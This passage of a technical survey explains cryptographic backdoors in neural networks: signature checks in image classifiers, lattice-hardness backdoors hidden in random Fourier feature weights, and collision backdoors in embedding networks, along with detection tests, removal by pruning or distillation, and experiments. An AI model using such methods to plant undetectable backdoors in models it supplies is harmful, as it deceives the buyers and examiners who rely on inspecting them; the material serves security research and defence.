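Pruning does not use gradients. As van Harskamp explains, fine-pruning removes units that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the network briefly. The unit that activates on a valid signature is inactive on all clean inputs, so it is an obvious candidate for removal, and tripling the network only gives the buyer three such units to remove. The theorem also does not protect a backdoor from a buyer who replaces the weights with random noise and retrains the network.

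Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers, removes the signature backdoor. By the backdoor's own security proof, the buyer's queries contain no valid signature, except with negligible probability, so the backdoored model answers them exactly as the original would have. Distillation therefore produces the same new model as it would have from the original, and the signing key gives no special power over that model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and Vafa, 2024) also proves that some backdoors can be removed without anyone detecting them.

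### Image classifiers and protective uses

The same mechanism can also protect a model. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody put a signature check into a classifier for this purpose in 2020. Legitimate inputs to that classifier carry signatures, and the check makes adversarial examples infeasible to find even though they exist.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tested malicious and protective uses of backdoors in image classifiers. They attached a signature check to ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and ran the network on CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. In the attack, the altered images carry a signature invisible to the eye.

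They proposed three protective uses. Watermarking lets an owner prove that a model is hers by showing that it gives prearranged wrong labels to 100 chosen images when they come with her signatures. Authentication limits useful answers to users who supply a valid key. Tracking makes each customer's copy give its own set of labels to the same 100 images, so the owner can tell whose copy leaked. The table shows the share of images that received the expected label.

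| Use | Condition | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No valid signature | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Attack | Valid signature | 0.80% | 1.03% |
| Watermark | No valid signatures | 14% | 0% |
| Watermark | Valid signatures | 100% | 100% |
| Authentication | Wrong key | 9.91% | 0.09% |
| Authentication | Valid key | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Tracking | Another customer's labels, average | 10.04% | 0.10% |
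| Tracking | The customer's own labels | 100% | 100% |

The clean models scored 92.26% and 80.11%, so the check had essentially no effect on accuracy until a valid signature appeared. With the wrong key, the authenticated models did no better than random guessing. In the tracking test with 100 simulated customers, the best match between a copy and someone else's labels was 23% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, both easy to distinguish from a 100% match.

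The experiments also show two practical limitations of the attack. The signature has to fit in the image. A 64-byte signature fitted into a CIFAR-10 image, but a 2,420-byte one from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, did not. The check also takes time. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, reading the message and signature out of the image took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying it with ResNet-18. Black-box undetectability is defined only in terms of the model's answers, so a tester who also timed the responses might notice a delay that a model of that size without a backdoor would not have.

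The theorem limits what testers can find by querying, but a buyer who has the model's files can look for the check and remove it. The theorem therefore does not support the claim by Ngo and colleagues that the attack is impossible to prevent under standard assumptions.

The same limitation weakens the protective uses. Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier as long as the check beside it stays intact. They acknowledge that the schemes require outsiders to have only query access, yet they introduce the watermark as a defence against someone who has stolen the model with malware or inside help. A thief with the complete model can delete the check. A thief who can only send queries can distil an unmarked copy, unless the owner limits the number of queries or requires authentication.

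## Backdoors hidden from inspection of the weights

To hide a backdoor from a buyer who has the model's files, the supplier must add no parts to the model and make all its weights look as if they came from honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to do this for learning with random features, a method that fixes a randomly drawn first layer and trains only the layer above it. Their backdoor is a secret pattern in the first layer's random numbers.

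### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m units. Each unit has a phase b and a weight vector g, with one weight for each of the D coordinates of the input. The training algorithm draws every weight from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and every phase uniformly between 0 and 1. It never changes them afterwards. Write ⟨g, x⟩ for the inner product of g and x, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. On input x, the unit outputs

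cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

One can picture ⟨g, x⟩ + b as a number of turns around a circle. Whole turns don't change the cosine, so only the fractional part matters. The cosine is 1 when the fractional part is 0 and −1 when it is one half.

The algorithm then trains one output weight for each unit. The model's score is the weighted sum of the units' outputs, and its answer is "approve" if the score is positive and "reject" if it is negative.

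Random units are useful because together they measure how similar two inputs are. For inputs x and x′ at distance r, the product of a unit's two outputs averages ½·exp(−2π²r²) over random units. This is 0.5 for identical inputs, about 0.23 at a distance of 0.2, and almost zero at a distance of 1. Older kernel methods compute such similarities directly between each new input and the training examples, which is slow for large data sets. With enough random units, a weighted sum of their outputs does nearly as well as a kernel method.

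### A secret that flips every cosine

The dishonest firm picks a secret vector s, which is the backdoor key. It draws each weight vector g from a distribution that looks Gaussian but makes ⟨g, s⟩ land very close to a half-integer, such as −3.5, 0.5 or 7.5. It otherwise follows the honest algorithm. To change the answer on an input x, the key holder submits x + s. This adds ⟨g, s⟩ to the number of turns in each unit, and because ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a whole number of turns plus a half, the sign of each unit's cosine reverses.

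Suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + b has a fractional part of 0.1 in one unit, so the unit outputs cos(36°) = 0.809. If ⟨g, s⟩ = 7.5, adding s moves the fractional part to 0.6, and the output becomes cos(216°) = −0.809. If ⟨g, s⟩ = 7.51, the fractional part becomes 0.61 and the output is −0.771, which is slightly off from the exact negative of the original output.

Since every unit's output flips sign, the score becomes roughly its negative and the answer reverses. The network computes the same cosines and weighted sum for ordinary and altered inputs, with no separate check for the key.

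The small errors could still add up. If each inner product is within τ of a half-integer, each output is off by at most 2πτ. If the vector of output weights has length 1, the total error in the score is at most 2πτ√m, so the answer reverses whenever the original score is further from zero than that.

Goldwasser and colleagues make a margin assumption, which requires the score of every valid input to be at least 1/mᵃ in size for some constant a. The firm can then make τ small enough by setting it to D⁻ᵇ with a large enough b. Their proof takes b to be greater than a + 10, but Collins and colleagues point out that the right choice also depends on how m grows with D. This gap in the presentation is easy to repair, since b can be any constant. The assumption is also mild. If it fails on some inputs, the backdoor still works on the others, and inputs very close to the boundary between the two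 answers are usually easy to flip by ordinary means.

### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

The tampered weight vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to s. If s has length 20, the layers are 1/20 apart, so about a hundred of them span most of the bell curve. In every other direction, the vectors follow an ordinary Gaussian. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows s can detect the layers by computing inner products with it, but in high dimensions they are very hard to find without s.

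The evidence for this comes from Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) introduced as a continuous version of Learning With Errors (LWE). LWE asks for the solution of a system of linear equations in whole numbers modulo q, where every equation is slightly wrong. In CLWE, each sample consists of a Gaussian vector y and a number z between 0 and 1. The solver has to tell whether every z is the fractional part of ⟨y, s⟩ plus a small Gaussian error, or every z is random.

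The proof that the backdoor is undetectable turns a detector into a CLWE solver:

1. Take CLWE samples, keep only those with z close to ½, and throw the z values away. If z was random, the remaining vectors y are Gaussian. If z came from a secret, they are Gaussian pancakes.
2. Use these vectors as the first-layer weights of a network, draw the phases and train the output weights in the usual way. The result is an honest model in the first case and a backdoored one in the second.
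3. Run the detector on the model. If it has an advantage of 0.1 in recognising backdoored models, it tells the two cases of CLWE apart with the same advantage.

The detector may read every weight and phase and all the training data, because step 2 produces them the same way in both cases. The argument has the same form as the earlier one about pseudorandom starting values, except that these random-looking numbers contain a structure the key holder can use.

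Bruna and colleagues prove that an efficient CLWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short-vector problems on every lattice. In n dimensions, the proof requires s to have length at least 2√n and the error to be no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. An efficient detector that worked only on typical backdoored models would therefore give such an algorithm even for the hardest lattices.

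The two problems are linked because the inner product of a vector in a lattice with a vector in its dual lattice is always a whole number. Suppose we know a point t = u + w, but not the dual lattice point u or the short offset w. For any vector y in the original lattice, ⟨y, t⟩ = ⟨y, u⟩ + ⟨y, w⟩. Since ⟨y, u⟩ is a whole number, the fractional part of ⟨y, t⟩ depends only on ⟨y, w⟩. After some rescaling and added noise, these fractional parts become CLWE samples with secret w. A solver that recovers w therefore also finds u, the dual lattice point near t. Repeating this inside a quantum procedure gives shorter and shorter lattice vectors.

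*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) removed the need for a quantum computer by reducing ordinary LWE directly to CLWE. An efficient detector could therefore also be used to break LWE on a classical computer.

This security depends on the errors in the inner products. If every ⟨g, s⟩ were exactly a half-integer, the supplier would get perfect flips, but the buyer could find s. Bruna and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for CLWE without errors, analogous to Gaussian elimination for exact linear equations. The supplier therefore has to choose errors large enough to hide s but small enough for the flips to work. The theorem allows this because the errors may be as small as any fixed power of 1/D.

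*Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists public-key encryption schemes based on Gaussian pancakes alongside the backdoor. As with Dual EC, a distribution that looks random to everyone except a key holder can be used for encryption as well as for planting a backdoor.

### Why spectral tests fail

The spectral tests that can expose poisoned models look for directions in which a set of vectors varies unusually. Such a test on the weight vectors g would have to detect that their variance along s differs from 1.

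The layers are so close together that they follow the bell curve almost perfectly, like the bars of a finely divided bar chart. A direct calculation shows that a key of length ½ would change the variance along s by about 14%, which is detectable from a few hundred weight vectors. A key of length 20 changes it by less than 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰, which is too little to detect from any feasible number of vectors.

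Bruna and colleagues describe this test as an algorithm for CLWE. It computes the covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction, and takes about exp(γ²) time, where γ is the length of the secret. This is why γ has to grow with the dimension. They also prove that a much wider class of methods, those that use the samples only through averages of quantities computed from one sample at a time, would need more than polynomially many averages.

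These results rule out only particular kinds of test, whereas the reduction to lattices rules out every efficient test if an unproved assumption holds. The two kinds of evidence support each other, since neither the obvious statistical attacks nor decades of work on lattices have produced an efficient detector.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

A buyer might demand proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, which cryptographic methods for verifying outsourced computation can provide. The dishonest firm can supply a valid proof, because it did run that algorithm on that data. The proof would help only if it also covered how the random numbers were generated. Publishing the random numbers would not help, because they are the first-layer weights, which the buyer already has.

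Similarly, a product could follow the Dual EC standard exactly and still contain the backdoor. In both cases, an inspector who checks each step of the computation finds nothing wrong, because the sabotage took place when somebody chose numbers that were supposed to be random.

Finding the Dual EC secret would not prove tampering, because the secret exists even if the designer was honest. But if a model's first layer was drawn honestly, there is almost certainly no vector similar in length to the key s whose inner products with all the weight vectors are near half-integers. With 1,200 units and a tolerance of 0.01, a given vector would pass by luck with probability of about 10⁻²⁰³⁹. An examiner who found s by searching with unlimited computing power, or anyone who obtained it from a leak, could therefore prove that the firm had tampered with the model.

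### The price of a small change

So far, s could involve every coordinate of the input. In D dimensions, s would then have length 2√D, which is 2,000 for an input with a million coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues shorten it by restricting the secret to k = D^(1/c) randomly chosen coordinates, where c is a constant. The weights follow the k-dimensional pancake distribution on those coordinates and are ordinary Gaussian numbers elsewhere. The key then changes only k coordinates and has length 2√k.

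The table gives the results for a million input coordinates.

| c | Coordinates changed | Length of the change | Dimension of the hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 63 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 32 | 11 | 32 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 |

With c = 3, the key changes only 100 of the million coordinates, but the proof rests on a CLWE problem in only about 100 dimensions, because someone who knew which coordinates mattered could ignore the others. The theorem still holds for every constant c, because D^(1/c) grows without limit as D grows. But it grows so slowly that, with c = 3, the input would need a billion coordinates to reach 1,000 dimensions.

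An outsider does not know which coordinates matter, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 from a million. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues does not use this uncertainty. Gupte and colleagues use it in a separate theorem about secrets with only k nonzero coordinates out of D. They show that this problem is hard if ordinary LWE is hard in ℓ dimensions with modulus q, provided that k·log₂(D/k) is much larger than ℓ·log₂ q. For k = 100 and D = 1,000,000, k·log₂(D/k) is about 1,330, so if q is around 1,000, ℓ has to be well below 133. Counting the hidden positions therefore doesn't extend the provable guarantee much beyond 100 dimensions.

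A larger c also does not reduce the change to each affected coordinate. A vector of length 2√k spread over k coordinates changes each by about 2 on average, whatever k is. If the coordinates are pixel values between 0 and 1, such a change would take them outside the permitted range. Collins and colleagues note that the construction assumes inputs that remain meaningful after the key is added.

### A version with ReLU units

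Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second construction to show that the method does not depend on cosines. Each hidden unit has a weight vector g and outputs ReLU(⟨g, x⟩) on input x. The model approves the input if the average output exceeds a threshold. An honest trainer draws the weights from a standard Gaussian. The dishonest firm draws them from a Gaussian with variance 1 + θ instead of 1 along a secret direction v, a vector of length 1 with few nonzero coordinates.

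To use the backdoor, the key holder adds a multiple of v to the input, which makes the inner products vary more from unit to unit. ReLU units replace negative values with 0, so wider variation raises the average output. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output is about 0.4σ. The backdoor can only turn rejections into approvals.

Finding v is an instance of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, the problem of finding a high-variance direction that involves few coordinates. Its hardness here follows from the planted clique conjecture. The conjecture concerns a random graph in which each pair of n points is connected with probability ½. Somebody may then have picked k of the points and connected them all to one another, forming a clique. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this happened if k is much smaller than √n. Because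 the conjecture concerns only random graphs, it lacks the support that CLWE gets from the hardest cases of lattice problems. The extra variance also stays hidden from a spectral test only because the network has too few units to estimate the variance precisely. The theorem covers networks in which the number of units is proportional to D.

The key may give its holder little advantage, because the average output of an honest network of this type depends almost entirely on the length of the input. Suppose θ = 1, the threshold is 1, and an input of length 1 is at right angles to v. To reach the threshold, the key holder has to add a vector of length about 1.63. Someone without the key can multiply the whole input by 2.51, which is a change of length 1.51. A larger θ would favour the key holder but also make v easier to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues present this version for its intuition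 and did not try to optimise it.

### What an outsider can do without the key

Christ and Gunn pointed out that the cosine construction has a similar weakness. Bogdanov and colleagues express it as a backdoor strength below one, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can.

The similarity formula suggests how this can happen. Inputs at a distance of 1 have almost unrelated unit outputs, so an outsider can add a random vector of length 1 to an input and get an answer that is close to a coin toss. If the answer doesn't change, she can try another vector, and the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 1 in 1,000. She can even put the whole change into a single coordinate, whereas the key holder in the example with c = 3 changes 100 coordinates by a total length of 20. The coin-toss estimate treats the trained output weights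 as unrelated to the random change, which is plausible but not exact.

It also conflicts with the estimate by Goldwasser and colleagues that natural adversarial examples require a change of about √D. A far smaller change is enough for random Fourier features with these weights, though the estimate may be typical of some classifiers.

The firm cannot solve the problem by choosing a much shorter key, because a short key would put the layers too far apart and the covariance test would detect it. But if a key is long enough to escape that test, random changes of the same length, or much shorter ones, also scramble the cosines. Training the output weights to be robust, which Goldwasser and colleagues allow, would not obviously help either. It can protect against small changes in the units' outputs, but a change of length 1 in the input alters those outputs completely.

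The observation does not affect the proof of undetectability. If CLWE is hard, the firm can still plant a secret vector that no efficient examiner can find. The key holder also keeps some advantages that the size of the change does not reflect. She needs neither the model nor any queries, because the same vector works on every input at the first attempt. She also reverses the score almost exactly, so a confident rejection becomes an equally confident approval, whereas a random change will usually produce a score near zero. No efficient outsider can find another vector of similar length that flips every cosine, because honest models almost never have such a vector and finding one would reveal the backdoor.

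The construction does not support the stronger conclusion that only the key holder can attack a model its buyer believes is robust. That would require an honest training method whose models resist attacks by outsiders.

Using the key also risks exposing it, because anyone who sees one input both before and after alteration can learn the key. Collins and colleagues add that repeated use could leave a recognisable pattern in stored inputs.

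The construction is also limited to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights keep the random values the firm drew. In most networks, training changes all of the initial random weights, which could destroy the relation between g and s. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

### An implementation in ordinary software

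Collins and colleagues published a working version of the cosine backdoor in September 2026, using only the Python libraries numpy and scipy. The first author works at a laboratory with an NSA e-mail address, and the others are at Old Dominion University. Their main model had 64 input coordinates, 1,200 cosine units and a key that used 10 of the coordinates. Trained on 6,000 examples, it classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model trained on the same data.

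In the first version, the real key flipped the answer on 86.9% of inputs, and a random fake key did so on 48.9%. The real key fell short of 100% because of the choice of τ. The researchers' program had picked the smallest exponent b that met its requirements, b = 1, which gave τ = 1/10. With 1,200 units, the errors could then add up to more than the score. When the researchers set b = 3 (τ = 1/1,000), the real key flipped between 99.8% and 99.9% of answers, while the fake key stayed at about 50%. The fake key's rate fits the calculation above, since almost any change of that length scrambles the cosines.

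The researchers wrote two programs for drawing the weights. The first draws Gaussian vectors and discards those whose inner product with the key is too far from a half-integer. At τ = 1/10 it keeps about a fifth of them, but with b = 3 and keys of 32 or more coordinates it would need between 10 million and 100 million draws to produce weights for 1,200 units. The second picks a layer and then a point within it, so it discards nothing.

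Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests for traces of the backdoor. Three examined the weights, including a spectral test that counts unusually large variances, and three compared the model's behaviour with that of a clean model. None showed a significant difference at the 5% level. Repeating the tests on models with up to 128 input coordinates, and keys involving between 5 and 40 of them, again showed no significant difference. With b = 3, the key flipped at least 99.9% of answers in every case.

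They saw no sign that the backdoor became easier to detect as the key touched a larger share of the coordinates, although they had expected it to. The theory gives no reason to expect this trend, because a key that touches more coordinates corresponds to a CLWE problem in more dimensions.

The experiments show that the mechanism works and can be built without special cryptographic software, but they provide little evidence about its security. Even for the key with 10 coordinates, which has length 6.3, the variance along the key differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³³⁰, so the spectral test would have failed even if the underlying CLWE problem were easy. A serious attempt at detection would use lattice algorithms to search for the key, which Collins and colleagues did not try. They state that they chose the sizes for convenience and that their results do not show CLWE to be hard at those sizes.

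## Backdoors hidden even from unlimited computation

An examiner with unlimited time could expose the random-features backdoor, because honestly drawn weights almost never contain a vector like its key. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor for deeper networks that even such an examiner could not reliably detect. Honest models also contain vectors that would work as its key, so finding one doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. Similarly, every Q in Dual EC has a secret number, whether or not anybody knows it. But unlike in Dual EC, the honest and backdoored distributions differ slightly, so the examiner can do slightly better than guessing.

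### Collisions instead of flipped labels

This backdoor keeps the model's output almost the same when the input changes a lot, whereas the classifier backdoors described so far use a slight change in the input to change the answer. Its key is a secret vector z with n entries, each 1 or −1. The key holder adds z to an input x, and the model gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. Such a pair of inputs is called a collision.

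*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) draws the same contrast for adversarial examples. Perturbation-based examples change the model's prediction while the true label stays the same. In an invariance-based example, the true label changes but the prediction does not, as when someone redraws a 3 as a 5 and the network still classifies it as a 3.

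Ordinary networks have this weakness too. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed how to arbitrarily change the content of almost any image without changing the network's activations. Protecting a model against small perturbations can make the weakness worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), a model trained to resist perturbations agreed with human labellers on only 12% of images that had been altered by hand to change their true label.

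Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a key holder could use collisions to cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems. For example, a service might compare uploaded pictures with a list of banned ones by turning each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring the distance between embeddings. The key holder could add a large enough multiple of z to a banned picture that people would see mostly static, and the service would still report a match.

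However, she cannot make two faces of her choice collide, because z is random and x + z looks like x with added noise. Adding z only once changes each pixel by one brightness level, which nobody would notice and a good model should ignore.

### Backdoor strength

Anyone can find some pairs of inputs with similar outputs, so the definition compares how close the key holder and an outsider can make the outputs. Let δ₀ be a distance such that, for every input, the key holder can find a different input whose output is within δ₀ of the original's. Let δ₁ be a distance such that no efficient adversary who has all the weights but not the key can find even one pair of different inputs with outputs within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability. The backdoor strength is the ratio δ₁/δ₀.

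If the key holder always gets within 0.001 and nobody else can get within 0.5, the strength is 500. A strength of 1 or less means the key gives no demonstrated benefit, which is the problem with the random-features backdoor.

The outsider may choose any two different inputs. She can therefore pick two that differ by 1 in a single coordinate, which naturally have similar outputs, and the key holder still has to do better with inputs that differ in every coordinate. Dividing each output distance by the corresponding input distance instead would change the strength by at most a factor of about B√n, where B is the largest value an input coordinate may take.

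### Three conditions on the network

The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of independent standard Gaussian numbers. It has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch distances much. If two vectors enter these layers at distance r, their outputs are between αr and βr apart, for fixed positive numbers α and β.
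- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random Gaussian matrices are a standard tool for compressing data. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a suitably scaled Gaussian matrix nearly preserves the lengths of all vectors in a set, provided that the set is not too large and was chosen before the matrix was drawn. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an adversary chooses the vector after seeing the matrix.

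The inputs must be bounded whole numbers because otherwise anyone could easily find a nonzero input that the matrix sends to 0. Suppose the matrix has one row, (1, 0.7). If fractions are allowed, solving a linear equation gives (0.7, −1), which the matrix sends to exactly 0. If arbitrarily large whole numbers are allowed, (7, −10) does the same. But if every entry must be −1, 0 or 1, the closest a nonzero input can get to 0 is 0.3, with (1, −1). With thousands of columns, some inputs get much closer to 0, but they are hard to find.

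In the second condition, the limit on stretching ensures that inputs that nearly collide after the first layer still nearly collide at the output. The limit on shrinking prevents outsiders from finding collisions that arise only in the later layers.

Many common designs fail these conditions. Most networks train their first layer, and ordinary ReLU units turn all negative numbers into 0, which removes the distance between them. Leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01, are acceptable. A layer narrower than the one before it also fails, because it erases some differences between its inputs. This normally rules out classifiers, including the bank's loan classifier, because they end in one or a few scores.

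### Choosing the secret before the matrix

In the simplest case, A has only one row. The signs in z divide the row's n numbers into two groups, and Az is the difference between the groups' sums. Finding a z that makes this difference tiny is the number partitioning problem.

For example, the numbers 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 split evenly, since 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4. The best known efficient method, by Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. Here the list becomes 6, 5, 4, 1; then 4, 1, 1; then 3, 1; and finally 2, so the method misses the even split. But someone who chooses the groups first can easily write down numbers that balance.

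The dishonest supplier does the same with m rows. She picks z at random and draws each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, conditioned on the row's inner product with z having absolute value at most κ√n, where κ is a very small number. Without this condition, the absolute value would typically be about √n. She then trains the later layers in the usual way. Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is tiny, the first layer gives almost the same result for x and x + z.

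As in the random-features backdoor, the supplier tampers only with the random numbers, and anyone who sees one input before and after it is changed can work out the key.

### Why the matrix is not exactly Gaussian

The supplier's matrix does not have exactly the honest distribution, even though z is random and the rows are Gaussian apart from one condition. The supplier is more likely to produce matrices with more solutions, meaning more sign vectors z that satisfy the condition.

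Suppose there were only two possible matrices, equally likely in the honest process, one with 90 solutions and the other with 110. A supplier who starts from a random solution gets the second matrix with probability 110/200 = 0.55 instead of 0.5. The total variation distance is therefore 0.05.

In general, if N(A) is the number of solutions for A, the supplier's process multiplies the honest probability density of A by N(A) and divides by the average of N. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the supplier's distribution would be identical to the honest one. Some cryptographic schemes have this property because they work in finite algebraic structures. Networks compute with real numbers, so the number of solutions varies from matrix to matrix, and most of the proof shows that it varies very little.

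Bogdanov and colleagues do this by comparing the average of N² with the square of the average of N. The average of N² counts pairs of sign vectors that are both solutions. If the two vectors in each pair were solutions independently of each other, the ratio of the two quantities would be 1. The overlap ρ between two vectors is the number of agreeing signs minus the number of disagreeing ones, divided by n. A pair with overlap ρ contributes at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2) to the ratio. For a random pair, ρ² is about 1/n, so the contribution is about 1 + m/(2n). The relative spread of the solution count is therefore about √(m/(2n)).

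The full proof also handles the rare pairs that overlap strongly. It shows that the total variation distance is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, when m grows but stays much smaller than n. This holds for κ down to roughly 2^(−n/m). When κ is much smaller than that, a typical honest matrix has no solution, so an unlimited examiner could recognise a tampered one by searching for z.

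Simply adding up the squares of all the weights gives a test that comes close to this limit, so an examiner with unlimited computing power can do little better. Each tampered row has almost no component in the direction of z, so the sum is about mn − m on average, compared with mn for honest weights. A tester who answers "backdoored" whenever the sum is below mn − m/2 has an advantage of order √(m/n).

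### Why z is hard to find

An unlimited examiner can find z by trying all 2ⁿ sign vectors, but an outsider with realistic resources cannot. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the entries of Ax are typically around 100 for a random sign vector x. The best known efficient algorithms find an x that brings them down to around 10, ignoring constants. The planted z makes them about 10⁻²⁸.

An outsider could try to approach z gradually, but she can barely tell when she is getting closer. Suppose she has a vector x that agrees with z in 60% of its signs, which practically never happens by chance. By direct calculation, Ax is then only about 2% shorter than usual, while its length varies by about 7% from one random vector to another.

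Work on this search problem, which mathematicians call the symmetric perceptron, points to the same conclusion. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, prove under a technical assumption that a planted solution is almost always "frozen", meaning no other solutions are near it. *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with methods from statistical physics. However, Perkins and Xu's theorem covers matrices whose numbers of rows and columns grow in proportion, while the backdoor needs far more columns than rows.

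Stronger evidence comes from lattices. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, show that a program for finding such vectors could also find short vectors in any lattice:

1. Start with a basis of long vectors for the lattice. Draw n random Gaussian points, spread widely enough that their positions within the lattice's repeating cells are almost uniform.
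2. Write these positions as coordinates in the basis. Whatever the lattice, they form a matrix that looks random, so the program works on it.
3. The program returns a combination of the points whose coordinates are almost whole numbers. The combination therefore lies very close to a lattice point, and that point is a shorter lattice vector than those in the basis.

Repeating these steps gives shorter and shorter lattice vectors. Building on this work, the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues shows that if standard lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can get the entries of Ax much below 1. In the example, no known algorithm can get the entries into the range between about 1 and 10, but the lattice proof does not rule out such an algorithm. The same paper gives evidence that an important class of algorithms cannot do much better than 10. The abstract of the backdoor paper by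 Bogdanov and colleagues states the assumption as LWE.

These results concern honest matrices, but an outsider attacks a tampered one. The total variation distance between the two distributions is not enough to extend them to tampered matrices. If the distance is 0.1, an adversary who never succeeds on honest matrices might still find z for a tenth of the tampered ones.

The bound on the solution count closes this gap. Because matrices with unusually many solutions contribute so little, an adversary who succeeds with probability p on tampered matrices must succeed with probability nearly p² on honest ones. An adversary who succeeded on a tenth of tampered matrices would therefore succeed on almost one in a hundred honest ones, which would contradict the lattice assumption. The small difference between the distributions may show that a backdoor is slightly more likely, but it does not help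 anyone find the key.

### The guarantee at a particular size

The theorem gives a backdoor strength of at least about

(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / √(nm),

leaving out constants and a small power of m. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is 2¹⁰⁰/1,000, or about 10²⁷, if the later layers preserve distances exactly. The bound on an examiner's advantage is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1.

The test that adds up squares has an advantage of about 0.03. Honest weights give a sum of about 1,000,000 and tampered ones about 999,900, but the sum varies by about 1,400 from one honest model to another. The test flags about 51.4% of tampered models and 48.6% of honest ones, so a buyer with a single model learns almost nothing from it. If a supplier sold thousands of models with independently planted keys, the buyers could pool their results and detect the tampering.

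The advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. To reduce √(m/n) to one in a million, the input would need a trillion times as many coordinates as the first layer has units. Unlike the guarantee for the random-features backdoor, this bound requires no unproved assumption. Only the claim that outsiders cannot find collisions relies on the assumed hardness of lattice problems.

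The guaranteed strength falls quickly with network depth. Each layer of leaky ReLU units with a slope of 0.01 may shrink distances by a factor of 100, so the proof divides the guarantee by 100 for each layer. In the example, ten such layers reduce it from 10²⁷ to about 10⁷, and fourteen reduce it below 1. The theorem still covers deep networks asymptotically, because 2^(n/m) can grow faster than these losses.

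Computer arithmetic also limits the strength. The proof allows the number of digits to grow with n, but ordinary 32-bit weights have only about seven decimal digits. Rounding the weights to that precision would typically raise the entries of Az from 10⁻²⁸ to around 10⁻⁶. By the same rough estimate, this leaves a still considerable strength of about 10⁵ before any losses in later layers.

### A network for pictures of clothes

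Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten categories. Their network computes embeddings, because a classifier's narrow last layer would break the second condition. Its first layer has 256 rows and 784 columns, one for each pixel. A penalty during training limited how much the later layers distorted distances.

A simple linear classifier using the embeddings labelled about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The researchers added a scaled-up z to increase the effect of the change. To keep the pixel values within range, they first made the pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their illustration, the embedding of an ankle boot is much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot.

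The demonstration shows that a useful network can meet the three conditions and that the collision works, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. Even without its constant and logarithmic factors, the bound is √(256/784), or about 0.57, which would allow an examiner a large advantage. An examiner could get an advantage of about 0.16 just by adding up the squares of the weights. The strength formula gives about 8/448, or 0.02, so it does not show that the key holder can do better than outsiders. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave the exact total variation distance for future work.

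### Searching for a planted vector

In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a solution in single matrices with 100 columns and ran several search algorithms on them. The table compares the size of Az for the planted vector with the best results of three algorithms. One picks the shortest column. Another goes through the columns in turn and chooses each entry of z to keep the running total short. The last finds a vector of fractions z with Az = 0 and rounds its entries to 1 or −1.

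| Rows | Planted vector | Shortest column | Column by column | Rounding | Best search ÷ planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 3.5 × 10⁸ |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 3.9 × 10⁸ |

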